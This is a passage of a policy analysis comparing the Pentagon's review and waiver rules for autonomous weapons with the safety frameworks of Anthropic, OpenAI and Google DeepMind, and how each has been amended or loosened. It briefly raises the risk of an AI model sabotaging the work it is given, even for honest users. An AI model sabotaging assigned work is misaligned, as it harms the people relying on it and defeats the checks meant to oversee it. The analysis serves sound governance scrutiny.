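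Anthropic's public risk reports are supposed to state whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly, and the trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. These checks could expose a poor decision, but they do not require anyone to announce that an exception was made.

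### Selected customers and temporary substitutes

Companies can also relax a safeguard for a few users. A vaccine researcher may need to ask detailed questions about a dangerous virus, which the classifiers that protect the public could block. Anthropic's policy allows for "trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards." In October 2024, Anthropic published plans, which it called non-binding, to vet partners for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. It described this vetting as a "compensating control."

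The Pentagon's waiver clause doesn't require any such control. Vetting customers is a sensible substitute for review when the risk is that a customer will make a weapon, though a thief could still steal a trusted customer's account. It does almost nothing about the risk that the model will sabotage its work, because that can happen to an honest laboratory too. The same problem would arise if the Army sent the unreviewed drone only to its best unit. Skilled soldiers are less likely to misuse the drone, but they can't stop it from mistaking buses for tanks if they have no way to intervene.

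Anthropic's 2024 policy had a better model for emergencies. If the full safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler to put in place but gave the same level of assurance. They had to share the plan with the board and the trust. For example, the company could block answers on a whole subject until it had a more precise filter. The deputy secretary could similarly allow the drone only over open desert until the urban tests were complete.

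The table compares the Pentagon's waiver with the two companies' current arrangements for competitors.

| | Pentagon | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | "Urgent military need," undefined | A rival's High or Critical model lacks comparable safeguards | None needed, unless rivals meet the industry-wide standard |
| Authority | Deputy secretary, if one of four officials asks | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | No separate permission needed |
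| Duration | No limit, but Congress gets an estimate | No limit | No limit |
| Disclosure | Defense committees within 30 days | Public acknowledgment, with no deadline | Public risk reports and regular briefings to the trust |
| Compensating measures | None required, though testing and legal duties remain | Stay safer than the rival and add no meaningful risk | Depends on the threshold, from existing protections to reporting alone |

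OpenAI has the best grounds for an exception on paper, because outsiders can often examine a rival's product, while the evidence for a military emergency may be secret. Its clause also requires the most in return for using it. The Pentagon does better on authority, because the official who grants the waiver is not the one who requests it, and on disclosure, because a law sets the deadline. None of the three provisions has an expiry date. This could matter a great deal for OpenAI if a rival publishes a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can take them back and the reason for weaker safeguards might never go away.

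### Whether a rule needs an exit

Defenders of waivers usually argue that people ignore or repeal a rule that allows no exceptions. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes the directive into law, it might preserve some power to waive or depart from it, in case the rules prove too rigid or go out of date. A waiver also limits the exception to the weapon that needs it. If no waiver existed and a war made the senior review intolerable for one drone, the secretary could rewrite the directive and exempt a hundred other weapons too.

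Anthropic's experience only partly supports this defense. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if adequate protections weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the 2026 rewrite says the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

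Anthropic replaced its rule even though the rule allowed an exception, and it did so before needing that exception. Its current policy says that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. An exception may make a rule easier to keep in an emergency, but it can't stop leaders from replacing a rule they no longer believe in.

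The post also acknowledges that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast," and that the company was responsible for that impression. An exit clause in the fine print lets an organization get credit for a strict promise while being bound only by a looser one. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about what such promises had originally meant. One granted that an earlier essay on the idea had discussed "escape clauses," but thought its promise to delay "if needed" would be a strange way of saying "unless other groups are not also delaying."

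Human Rights Watch regards the Pentagon's waiver as a loophole and wants its use to be limited and transparent. It points out that the directive allows autonomous weapons that target people, subject to a senior review that the department can waive. Unlike the exemptions, the waiver can cover these weapons. An undefined emergency power seems especially inappropriate for deciding whether a machine may choose which people to kill.

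A permanent emergency would make the loophole much larger, and the Pentagon often describes its situation as one. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 5 memo requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report each case to the task force that coordinates the counter-drone effort. In the memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls small drones "the defining threat of our time" and promises that "self-imposed restrictions" won't delay protection against them.

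Many counter-drone weapons are exempt from the senior review, and they may have to work within seconds, so the memo isn't evidence that anyone is abusing the waiver. But in his January memo on AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he applies similar reasoning much more widely, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An official who accepts that as a general rule could find an urgent military need for almost any autonomous weapon. Similarly, an AI company in a close race could usually find a competitor with weaker safeguards, though OpenAI would also have to show that the competitor's model was comparably dangerous.

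The objection is right that the stated ground for a waiver will exclude few requests. A proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would set a narrower test, an "imminent threat" to national security, but the secretary would still decide what counted as imminent. A time limit would probably limit waivers more than narrower wording would. If the tank-hunting drone's waiver expired after six months, the Army would have to ask again, and by then the deputy secretary could see how often the drone had hit the wrong target.

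## How the rules themselves are changed

A waiver exempts one weapon from the senior review, but an amendment can permanently exempt a whole class of weapons, and it doesn't require an emergency. At the Pentagon, the deputy secretary of defense can both grant waivers and amend the directive. Ashton Carter signed the 2012 version as deputy secretary, and Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 version.

On January 25, 2023, the rewritten directive exempted supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles from senior approval. Before then, the Navy would have needed approval from three senior officials to put automatic missile defenses on an uncrewed vessel with an operator supervising from somewhere else. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) gives nearly the same example, using the Navy's Aegis air-defense system. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive. There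 may have been good reasons for the exemption, but it removed the approval requirement without making the weapon safer.

### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

The Pentagon has changed the substance of the directive only once. A 2017 amendment just updated job titles and references. Human Rights Watch points out that department rules require officials to update or cancel a directive within ten years, so a rewrite was due in November 2022 regardless of the old text's merits.

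The table's last column is a judgment about whether each change makes an autonomous weapon harder to field, makes it easier to field, or mainly explains the rule.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Two undersecretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the same three each time | The vice chairman replaces the chairman, and one undersecretary differs between stages | Little change |
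| Defense of crewed ships and bases | Exempt for onboard or static defense | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere on a network | Looser |
| Defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles | Needs review | Exempt if supervised and aimed at equipment | Looser |
| Weapons with several modes | A rule about lost radio links on uncrewed platforms | Any autonomous mode counts, unless another exemption applies | Clearer, slightly tighter |
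| Changes to an approved weapon | No express rule on a new review | New review if the change is substantial | Tighter |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | Excludes a mere type of target | Tighter |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| What tests must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
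| New operating states after initial operational tests | Testers must examine each one | They do so as the test director orders | Looser |
| AI principles | None | The weapon's AI must follow them | Tighter on paper |
| Record of an exemption | None required | Purchasing rules must require one | Tighter |
| Working group | None | Advises services and signers | Clearer |
| Waiver | Three signers may ask, and the legal review stays | Any one of four may ask, with no express exception for the legal review | Looser |

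The rule on modified weapons is probably the most important tightening, and Scharre calls it particularly consequential. The old text required approval before commanders modified an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption, but had no express rule for a weapon changed after passing the review. Human Rights Watch thinks the new rule could address an older complaint that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

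The definition of a target group also affects which weapons need review. Under the 2012 text, the Army could have kept the hypothetical tank-hunting drone out of review by arguing that "every tank of this model" was a group the operator had selected, but the 2023 text rules out that argument.

The exemptions for defensive weapons became broader. In 2012 they covered weapons on a crewed ship or at a crewed base, so somebody was usually close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Scharre notes that the new wording removes this physical control, since the weapon can now be far from the people it protects. An operator must still be able to stop it remotely, but can't do so if the communications link fails.

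Under the old directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to pick new targets by itself if it lost communications. The rule that replaced this one covers more weapons, because it also applies to crewed platforms and to any autonomous mode, however it is activated. But the new rule depends on whether the designers intended the weapon to have such a mode, whereas the old one required them to design the weapon to prevent this behavior.

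A less noticed change made some testing discretionary. After a weapon's first operational tests, a software update may put it into an operating state that nobody has seen before. The 2012 text of the directive required testers to examine each such state. The 2023 text lets the director of operational testing decide whether to test it. Hegseth later cut the director's office by about half, and an overstretched director can now skip the test without violating the directive.

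In the waiver clause, the change from "and" to "or" may matter more than the lost exception for the legal review. The old clause let the two undersecretaries "and" the chairman request a waiver, which a careful lawyer could read as requiring all three to ask together. Under the new clause, one official is plainly enough. The new clause also drops "operational" from "urgent military operational need," which makes it easier to cite a war that has not started.

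### Clarification or change

The Pentagon presented the rewrite as a clarification. Horowitz, whose office was in charge of it, told Breaking Defense on the day of its release that it was "not a major policy change." Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, largely agreed, finding the text clearer but little changed in substance. A later Breaking Defense article noted that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a full-page flowchart, but reported that advocates and experts expected it to help weapons programs because it imposed no major new limits.

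They are right about the basic design, which still has two stages and three signatures at each. But if a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat needed three signatures one day and none the next, the policy has changed for whoever is building the gun. Scharre's reading is the most useful one available because he goes clause by clause and finds that some changes loosened the rules and others tightened them.

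Clearer wording can lead to more weapon approvals. Some officers had thought the old directive banned weapons that it allowed. Once the new wording clears up that misunderstanding, they may propose weapons they would not have proposed before, though no requirement has been relaxed. Human Rights Watch makes the related point that more specific procedures may speed up development.

Human Rights Watch also objects to several changes of wording, and some of its objections are stronger than others. It and Scharre both rightly regard "sufficient confidence" as weaker than "ensure." The weaker phrase is also more realistic, because no affordable number of tests can ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts, but nobody has defined "sufficient."

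The organization noticed that "will" had replaced "shall" throughout, which might mean the text now predicts actions instead of requiring them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's style guide forbids "shall," which seems to be true and to settle the matter.

The new directive drops the word "control." The 2012 version guarded against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties," while the new one guards against unauthorized parties interfering with the weapon's operation. The new wording if anything covers more, so soldiers lost little protection. The official said the old word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. American diplomats had also spent years resisting "meaningful human control," so they had an obvious reason to want the word removed from their own country's directive.

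Finally, Human Rights Watch fears that the new definition of an unintended engagement covers only force directed at the wrong target and leaves out other unintended harm, such as the destruction of civilian infrastructure. The Pentagon official said the aim had been to broaden the definition. The fear looks overstated, because both versions of the definition expressly include unacceptable collateral damage. A strike that hit the right tank and destroyed a water plant beside it could still count as an unintended engagement.

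### A deadline that passed

The update the White House ordered in June 2026 must fit the general policy of its memorandum, which calls for both faster deployment and rigorous testing. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, due within the same 90 days.

The September 3 deadline passed without a public text. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still cited the 2023 version on September 23 and treated revision as one of several fashionable remedies for slow procurement. The Pentagon may have issued an update privately, though it cleared both earlier versions for public release.

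Even if the secretary changed the directive privately, Section 251 of the defense act for fiscal 2024 would require him to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days, describe the change and explain the reasons for it. If Hegseth had signed a new version on the last permitted day, the committees should have heard by October 3. The law doesn't require public notice or give the committees power to stop the change. A service might already be relying on a new exemption by the time the committees learn of it.

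Missing the deadline has had no visible consequences. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so only the president could hold Hegseth to the date. Work on fielding drones has a firmer timetable. According to Vincent, the November 30 memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command sets a date of December 31 for consulting Congress and January 7 for nominating a commander. For now, the delay helps people who like the review as it is, because the 2023 text stays in force until somebody replaces it.

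### The argument over a quick rewrite

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, was the most prominent objector. Besides friendly fire, Gallego (2026) raises a danger that people debating killer robots tend to overlook. American forces depend on other countries for bases and overflight, so an enemy who tricked a hastily fielded weapon into killing local civilians might get the Americans expelled, which would be worth more to that enemy than destroying the weapon. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and whether the group developing such weapons had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

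About a week later he had received no answer, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defense official told NOTUS in a statement that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." Horowitz had published an article a year earlier to dispel this myth. The official may have believed it, but the mistake makes a rewrite of the directive harder to judge. People who trust the statement would see a new text as weaker if it openly allowed what the old one already allowed, and they could overlook the loss of a real safeguard, such as the limit on the area of an attack.

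Still, the case for revising the directive is fairly strong. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz writes that people already expected an update and that the pace of technical change justifies one. He adds that the directive could be made easier to read, since outsiders now scrutinize a document meant for Pentagon staff. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later.

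Horowitz also told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Troops have reason to, since an unreliable weapon may kill them. But a reliable weapon can still carry out a bad decision. The review also covers human judgment and risks to bystanders, where a commander's own interest is a weaker safeguard. Horowitz doubts whether people will trust this White House to apply a policy of responsible AI, and says everything depends on what the update contains.

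Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, wants Congress to put the revised rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. That would stop a later secretary from quietly rewriting them, but it would also make permanent a text that nobody outside the department has seen. If Rounds is right about the pace of change, the statute would become outdated. Congress would do better to put into law only the parts that should not depend on technology, such as who must approve a weapon, and leave the technical standards to the department.

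Wood and Hamilton think that shortening the review by cutting signatures would not solve the main difficulty. A military can retrain a drone's software on fresh data from the front faster than testers can check the previous version, and small changes in the data can alter the software's behavior in ways that are hard to understand. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review happens during development instead of starting once the weapon is finished. The Pentagon could try this under the existing directive.

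The proposal's weakness is that the advisers would give advice only at the company's discretion. They could help a well-meaning engineer avoid a mistake, and so make the formal review quicker, but they could not replace that review, because a company could ignore advice it disliked.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

AI companies revise their rules much more often than the Pentagon does. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Many revisions have been small, but three show how a review requirement can change.

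In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the first version of the policy. The new version allowed more time between tests and dropped a promise to define the next tier of dangerous abilities before training models that had reached the current one. Anthropic said a year's experience had shown that it needed more flexibility. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates such policies, lowered the company's score because descriptions had replaced some measurable thresholds. Both had a point, since some of the early numbers were guesses, but even a guessed number gives outsiders something they can check, which a description rarely does.

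The second revision took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. That model was the company's first to get the third tier of safeguards, which included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. The previous text required protection against theft by the company's own employees. The revision dropped this requirement for employees who had, or could request, access to systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, complained that the company had weakened its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

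It is very hard to stop a determined employee who needs the weights to do their job, and a standard that no company can meet is of little use. Anthropic might well have narrowed the requirement for these reasons even if no model had been awaiting release. But outsiders can't tell, because it made the change just before it would have had to meet the old requirement. The change was a legitimate amendment, which Anthropic published, but it had the same practical effect as a waiver.

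The third revision, in February 2026, removed the general promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic was worried about pausing alone. It also said that governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped for and that a single company may not be able to put the strongest security measures in place. Jared Kaplan, the officer responsible for the policy, told *Time* that it wouldn't have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

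Anthropic also argued that it could have nominally kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but that this would have been worse. This is a good argument, because a company that weakens a commitment this way can keep taking credit for it, while openly withdrawing the commitment gives critics something definite to object to.

Along with the risk reports, the new version added a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if its leaders both believed they were ahead in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Those leaders judge both conditions themselves, and in a close race they could sincerely conclude every month that they weren't ahead.

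Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, told *Time* he was concerned that without firm thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. More reporting only partly addresses this concern. A reader of twelve successive risk reports might see the trend, but each report could show only a slightly higher risk than the last, and nothing would oblige the company to stop.

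The promise was also weaker than it looked, since the company that made it could remove it. It still affected behavior while it lasted, because staff had to prepare safeguards for a threshold they expected to cross, and the company would have been embarrassed to reach it without them. The promise is not known to have been blocking any release when Anthropic withdrew it, so the withdrawal is less suspicious than the change of May 2025, although it was a far larger change.

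### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, allowed release only if the risk that remained after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version dropped that rating and lets OpenAI release a model with High abilities if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Staff previously had to assign a score, and a score of "high" ruled out release, whereas now they write an argument and the company's leaders decide whether it is good enough. In principle, the two rules could still give the same answer every time.

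Besides dropping persuasion and adding the exception that applies when rivals are careless, the same revision ended OpenAI's commitment to test at every doubling of effective compute. It also added detailed reports on safeguards and brought some agents used only by staff under the framework. OpenAI said it needed clearer priorities and a process that could keep up with more frequent releases.

OpenAI published a list of the changes, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that it didn't mention that the framework no longer generally required tests of fine-tuned versions of a model. This omission is a good reason to compare the old and new texts in full, as Scharre did with the directive.

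The timing was also tight at OpenAI, which adopted the new framework on April 15, 2025, and released o3, the first model launched under it, the next day. OpenAI found that o3 fell short of High in every tracked area, so the old rules might well have allowed the release too. But the new rules no longer required the company to rate how persuasive the model was.

Google DeepMind described its first framework, published in May 2024, as exploratory and expected it to change a good deal. Under that version, the company would put development or deployment on hold or take other precautions if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version relied more on an internal body approving a safety case before release, while making many of its safeguards recommendations for the whole industry. The September 2025 version added the manipulation threshold and the safety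 cases for internal use. As with the directive, one revision can add a review and another can weaken its requirements, so the number of changes gives little indication of whether a policy is becoming stricter.

### Changing the rule while a model waits

The Pentagon's signers cannot veto amendments to the directive. If the undersecretary for policy refuses to approve the tank-hunting drone, the deputy secretary could exempt drones of that kind a month later. The undersecretary would probably hear about the change in advance, since the policy office is responsible for the directive's text.

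Anthropic's 2024 policy had a more demanding procedure for changes. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed them, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company had to publish the new text before it took effect and record the differences in a change log. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide, as they do for a release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework does not clearly identify who must approve changes.

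Board approval makes it harder for an executive to change the rules alone, and advance publication gives critics a chance to object. But Anthropic's policy set no minimum notice, and the company gave only eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. California's frontier AI law now requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The Pentagon has the same amount of time to notify Congress, and in both cases the notice can come after the change has taken effect. A company could amend its framework, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later.

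None of these procedures forbids loosening a rule to benefit a weapon or model already under review. A simple remedy would be to judge each weapon or model by the rules in force when its review began, unless the new rules are stricter. An organization facing an emergency could still use a waiver, but it would have to admit that it was making an exception.

The yearly review that the White House ordered might help a little by giving revisions a regular schedule, though the memorandum doesn't mention this benefit. If the Pentagon normally revised the directive every September, a new exemption issued in March, while a particular drone awaited approval, would be much easier to recognize as one written for that drone.

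## What is known of the military reviews carried out

No official is known to have publicly named a weapon that passed or failed the senior review. Until 2022, the Pentagon said that no weapon had gone through it. Since January 2023, officials have declined to say whether any has.

### From "none" to no comment

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." The Congressional Research Service (2019) wrote that month that the United States had none to review because it was not developing lethal autonomous weapons. Three years later Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

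The Pentagon's answer changed within days of the new directive. On January 30, 2023, groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked the Pentagon how it had used the review in the past. It told them it couldn't comment on specific weapons, according to the campaign's founding coordinator in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports more refusals that year, including one from Horowitz, who would say only that "lots of conversations" were always going on about different systems. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that in November a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. DefenseScoop (2024) still found officials "tight-lipped."

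A rule against discussing particular weapons doesn't fully explain the change, because answering "none" doesn't identify any weapon. Officials may have stopped saying "none" because it was no longer true, or because they wanted to keep future reviews secret. To do that, they would have to stop answering before the first review began, since a later switch from "none" to declining to comment would suggest that one was under way. Their silence is therefore weak evidence by itself that a review has taken place.

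Stronger evidence that reviews have begun comes from August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," but could say little more because it was "not unclassified." The expert added that the department was putting the rigor of the new version of the policy into practice. This probably means the department had begun reviewing at least one weapon. It could instead refer to setting up the working group, but the department had already announced that group and would have had little reason to keep the work secret. The expert, who was anonymous, did not say whether any weapon had passed review.

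The Congressional Research Service has also become less definite about whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2022 it wrote that the country did not have them, but its March 2026 primer no longer includes that statement.

Horowitz has spoken freely about the reviews since leaving the Pentagon, but in his main public accounts he has not said how many were carried out. He told Schneider in an interview that he found it hard to imagine weapons run by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, passing the review. This forecast about hypothetical weapons suggests he thinks the review could stop some weapons, even though he has also called it a simple checklist.

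### Replicator

The Replicator program might have included weapons that needed the review. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, seven months after she signed the rewritten directive. It aimed to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning drones and boats cheap enough to lose, within two years. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, puts the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

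"Autonomous" has a wider meaning here than in the directive, since a drone that flies itself may still need a person to choose its target. Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and the program's two best-known munitions support her statement. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the first batch included the Switchblade 600, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command later announced wider fielding and experiments with the Altius-600. Operators have reportedly chosen the targets for both, which would make them semi-autonomous and exempt if they have no autonomous mode.

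Whether the Altius drone needs senior approval depends on its operator's role. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who is only "on the loop." If it were used to attack in that mode, it would need both approvals. If an operator must approve every target, it might need neither. It is unclear from the public announcements which modes the military's version has.

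Most of the program is secret. By November 2024 the Pentagon had given contracts to more than 30 hardware and software companies, but had named only a fraction of them. Hicks and Sherman write that officials decided early never to release some details, mainly to keep them from China. The systems the Pentagon has not named could easily include a weapon that went through the senior review.

Hicks and Sherman describe how officials chose the first systems. They mention checks on military need, manufacturing capacity, contracts and funding, but no senior review. This is slight evidence that those systems did not need one. But a review could have taken place and gone unmentioned, either because their history is mostly about buying drones quickly or because Pentagon security reviewers checked the article before publication.

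Replicator's second batch emphasized software that lets different kinds of drones work together while an enemy tries to disrupt them. Such software could turn a drone that waits to be given a target into one that picks its own, and the directive would then require a review of the modified weapon. A drone could be exempt when the military buys it and need both approvals a year later, after a software update.

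Hicks, who could waive the review, led Replicator's steering group with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whose sign-off the review required. Their involvement could have made an honest review faster, because Hicks wanted officials to settle questions together on a secure call instead of passing memos between offices. It also meant that two people responsible for delivering the drones would have had to judge them, though neither is known to have cut a review short.

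Hicks and Sherman complain that many Pentagon offices could each stop a program but none could approve one alone, though they accept that such checks might be vital. The senior review of autonomous weapons is a check of this kind.

A former official at the Defense Innovation Unit, which coordinated Replicator, said the military had received hundreds of systems by June 2025 and had put "thousands more on contract" (Aviation Today, 2025). Later that year the work moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether the program met its original goal on time.

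### The yearly report to Congress

Congress asked for the missing numbers in *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, section 1066 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. The secretary of defense must send the congressional defense committees a report by December 31 each year from 2025 through 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that:

1. senior officials have approved for use under the directive, with dates
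2. have received a waiver of the review, with dates
3. are under review
4. failed to win approval during a review.

The report must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, which would probably contain any names. Like the waiver notices, the report goes only to the committees and might not become public.

The first report was to cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary." It could therefore go back to 2012 and show whether the spokesperson was right in 2019, or it could cover only recent years.

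It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered that report on time. The Congressional Research Service's March primer and its April paper, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), both described the requirement without citing a report. The primer also described the duty to notify Congress of waivers without mentioning any notice. This suggests that neither a report nor a notice was public by then, although the Pentagon may have sent both to the committees. The second report is due on December 31, 2026.

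Even a complete report would omit some weapons. The list of approvals covers weapons approved "for use," so a weapon that has passed the first review but is still in development might not appear on any list. A weapon that a service has classified as exempt or semi-autonomous would not appear either. The lists would therefore omit most automatic defenses, although these can also make serious mistakes. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot air-defense launchers fired in error in 2003.

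The lists also leave out proposals that a service withdrew or redesigned before the officials decided. A service that expects a refusal has good reason to withdraw its proposal first, so an absence of listed refusals would not prove that the officials had accepted everything the services wanted.

### Why the record might be empty

There are several possible explanations, and some would produce the same report to Congress.

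| Explanation | What the lists would show | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon needed the review | Nothing | Program files in which people always choose the targets |
| Services designed weapons to avoid it | Nothing | Exemption records, and designs that lost an autonomous mode after legal or policy advice |
| The review deterred proposals | Nothing, or very little | Abandoned proposals whose authors cite the review |
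| The deputy secretary waived it | Waivers | Notices to Congress for waivers since December 2025 |
| Officials approved weapons in secret | Approvals, perhaps only in the annex | Signed decisions and test files |

Most likely, no weapon needed the review before 2023. Horowitz, who was in a position to know, said so. Even the most advanced programs, such as the Air Force's drones meant to fly alongside piloted jets, were still experimental in early 2023, according to Breaking Defense, so they did not yet need approval.

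This explanation has become less convincing over time. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia deployed an autonomous munition called the V2U in February 2025. The weapon can reportedly find, choose and attack targets by itself. It would be a little surprising if the American military, which has far more money and a strong interest in fighting despite jamming, had proposed nothing similar since.

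Some services may have designed their weapons to avoid the review, but requiring an operator to approve each strike doesn't prove that they did. Commanders may want that approval because they don't trust the software yet. Better evidence would be that engineers removed a working autonomous mode after learning that it would need three signatures.

The exemption added in 2023 for defending uncrewed vehicles gives designers another way to avoid senior approval. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending." His example was a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without anyone having sought senior approval. An operator would still have to supervise it, but Kallenborn is right that almost any weapon in enemy territory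 could count as defensive.

The 2019 statement that no weapon had been "required" to undergo the review doesn't rule out waivers. Breaking Defense noted that the wording could mean the deputy secretary had excused one. Horowitz's 2022 statement makes this less likely, because a weapon that needed a waiver would presumably have triggered the process. The Congressional Research Service's statement that the United States wasn't developing such weapons is also evidence against early waivers. Neither statement shows whether any waivers have been granted since 2023.

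Secret reviews best fit the evidence for that period, because they would explain both the official silence and the August 2023 remark. But the reviews may not have ended in approval. For example, the department may have started one and then abandoned the weapon.

A service might also have fielded a weapon that needed the review without asking for one. There is no public evidence of this, but officials told the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that some weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes the office's October report. Those guidelines are separate from the senior review, but a service that neglects them could neglect the review too. The yearly lists would reveal a missed review only if someone compared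 them with the weapons in use.

### Deterred or simply unused

A review can keep a bad weapon out of the field without anyone refusing it. For example, the Army might drop its hypothetical tank-hunting drone because it knows that the test results won't satisfy the three signers. The official record would then be blank, but it would also be blank if the Army had never wanted such a drone and the review had achieved nothing.

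Allen thinks the review is very demanding, which makes it plausible that it discourages the military from putting weapons forward. Horowitz disagrees that it is very demanding, but he too wrote in 2025 that "fear of bureaucratic constraints" was holding the military back. Officers who have never been through the review know it only by reputation.

Confusion about the review procedure may have deterred officers as much as the standards did. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the old directive it wasn't clear whom to talk to or how to start a review. An officer who gives up for that reason, or because he wrongly thinks autonomous weapons are banned, is as likely to drop a good drone as a bad one, so this deterrence makes the force smaller without making it much safer.

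The working group's files could probably show which of these cases occurred. If the services asked the group for advice and then narrowed a drone's search area, improved its tests or withdrew it, the review was affecting weapons before anyone had to refuse one. If nobody asked, the review was probably unused, unless officers were too discouraged to ask. Congress could learn much of this by adding withdrawn and redesigned weapons to the section 1066 lists.

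A few approvals would also be useful evidence. If the review deters only weak proposals, the services should still submit strong ones, and some of those should pass. If the lists show no approvals after several years of heavy spending on drones, it will be hard to argue that the review is selecting good weapons. More likely, the services will have avoided the review or decided they don't want weapons that choose their own targets.

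### More drones, the same three signatures

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is much more ambitious than Replicator. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, and its mission, according to the November memo obtained by Vincent, is to rapidly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities." Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command.

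Spending had already grown well beyond Replicator's $1 billion. Hicks and Sherman estimate that a July 2025 budget law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems in Replicator's first phase. They also cite the Army's plan to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. Many of these drones will be unarmed or will attack only targets that a person has chosen. But Just Security points to projects that might eventually produce weapons that choose their own targets, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

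The number of reviews depends more on how many weapon designs there are, and how often they change, than on the budget, because officials review each type of weapon rather than each drone. At two approvals per type, a million identical drones could need only two approvals, while a hundred small batches with different software could need two hundred.

Suppose the new command had no exemption and wanted 20 different weapons that choose their own targets. Each weapon would need two approvals, and three officials would sign each approval, for a total of 120 signatures. If every weapon then had one substantial change a year, the officials would have to sign another 120 times each year. They could manage this if the working group prepared the cases well, but they also have the rest of the Pentagon's business to attend to.

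Monthly changes of that size would require 1,440 signatures a year, and no senior official could study that many cases properly. The command would have to get approvals broad enough to cover most updates in advance, or update less often.

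## What the AI companies' gates have stopped or delayed

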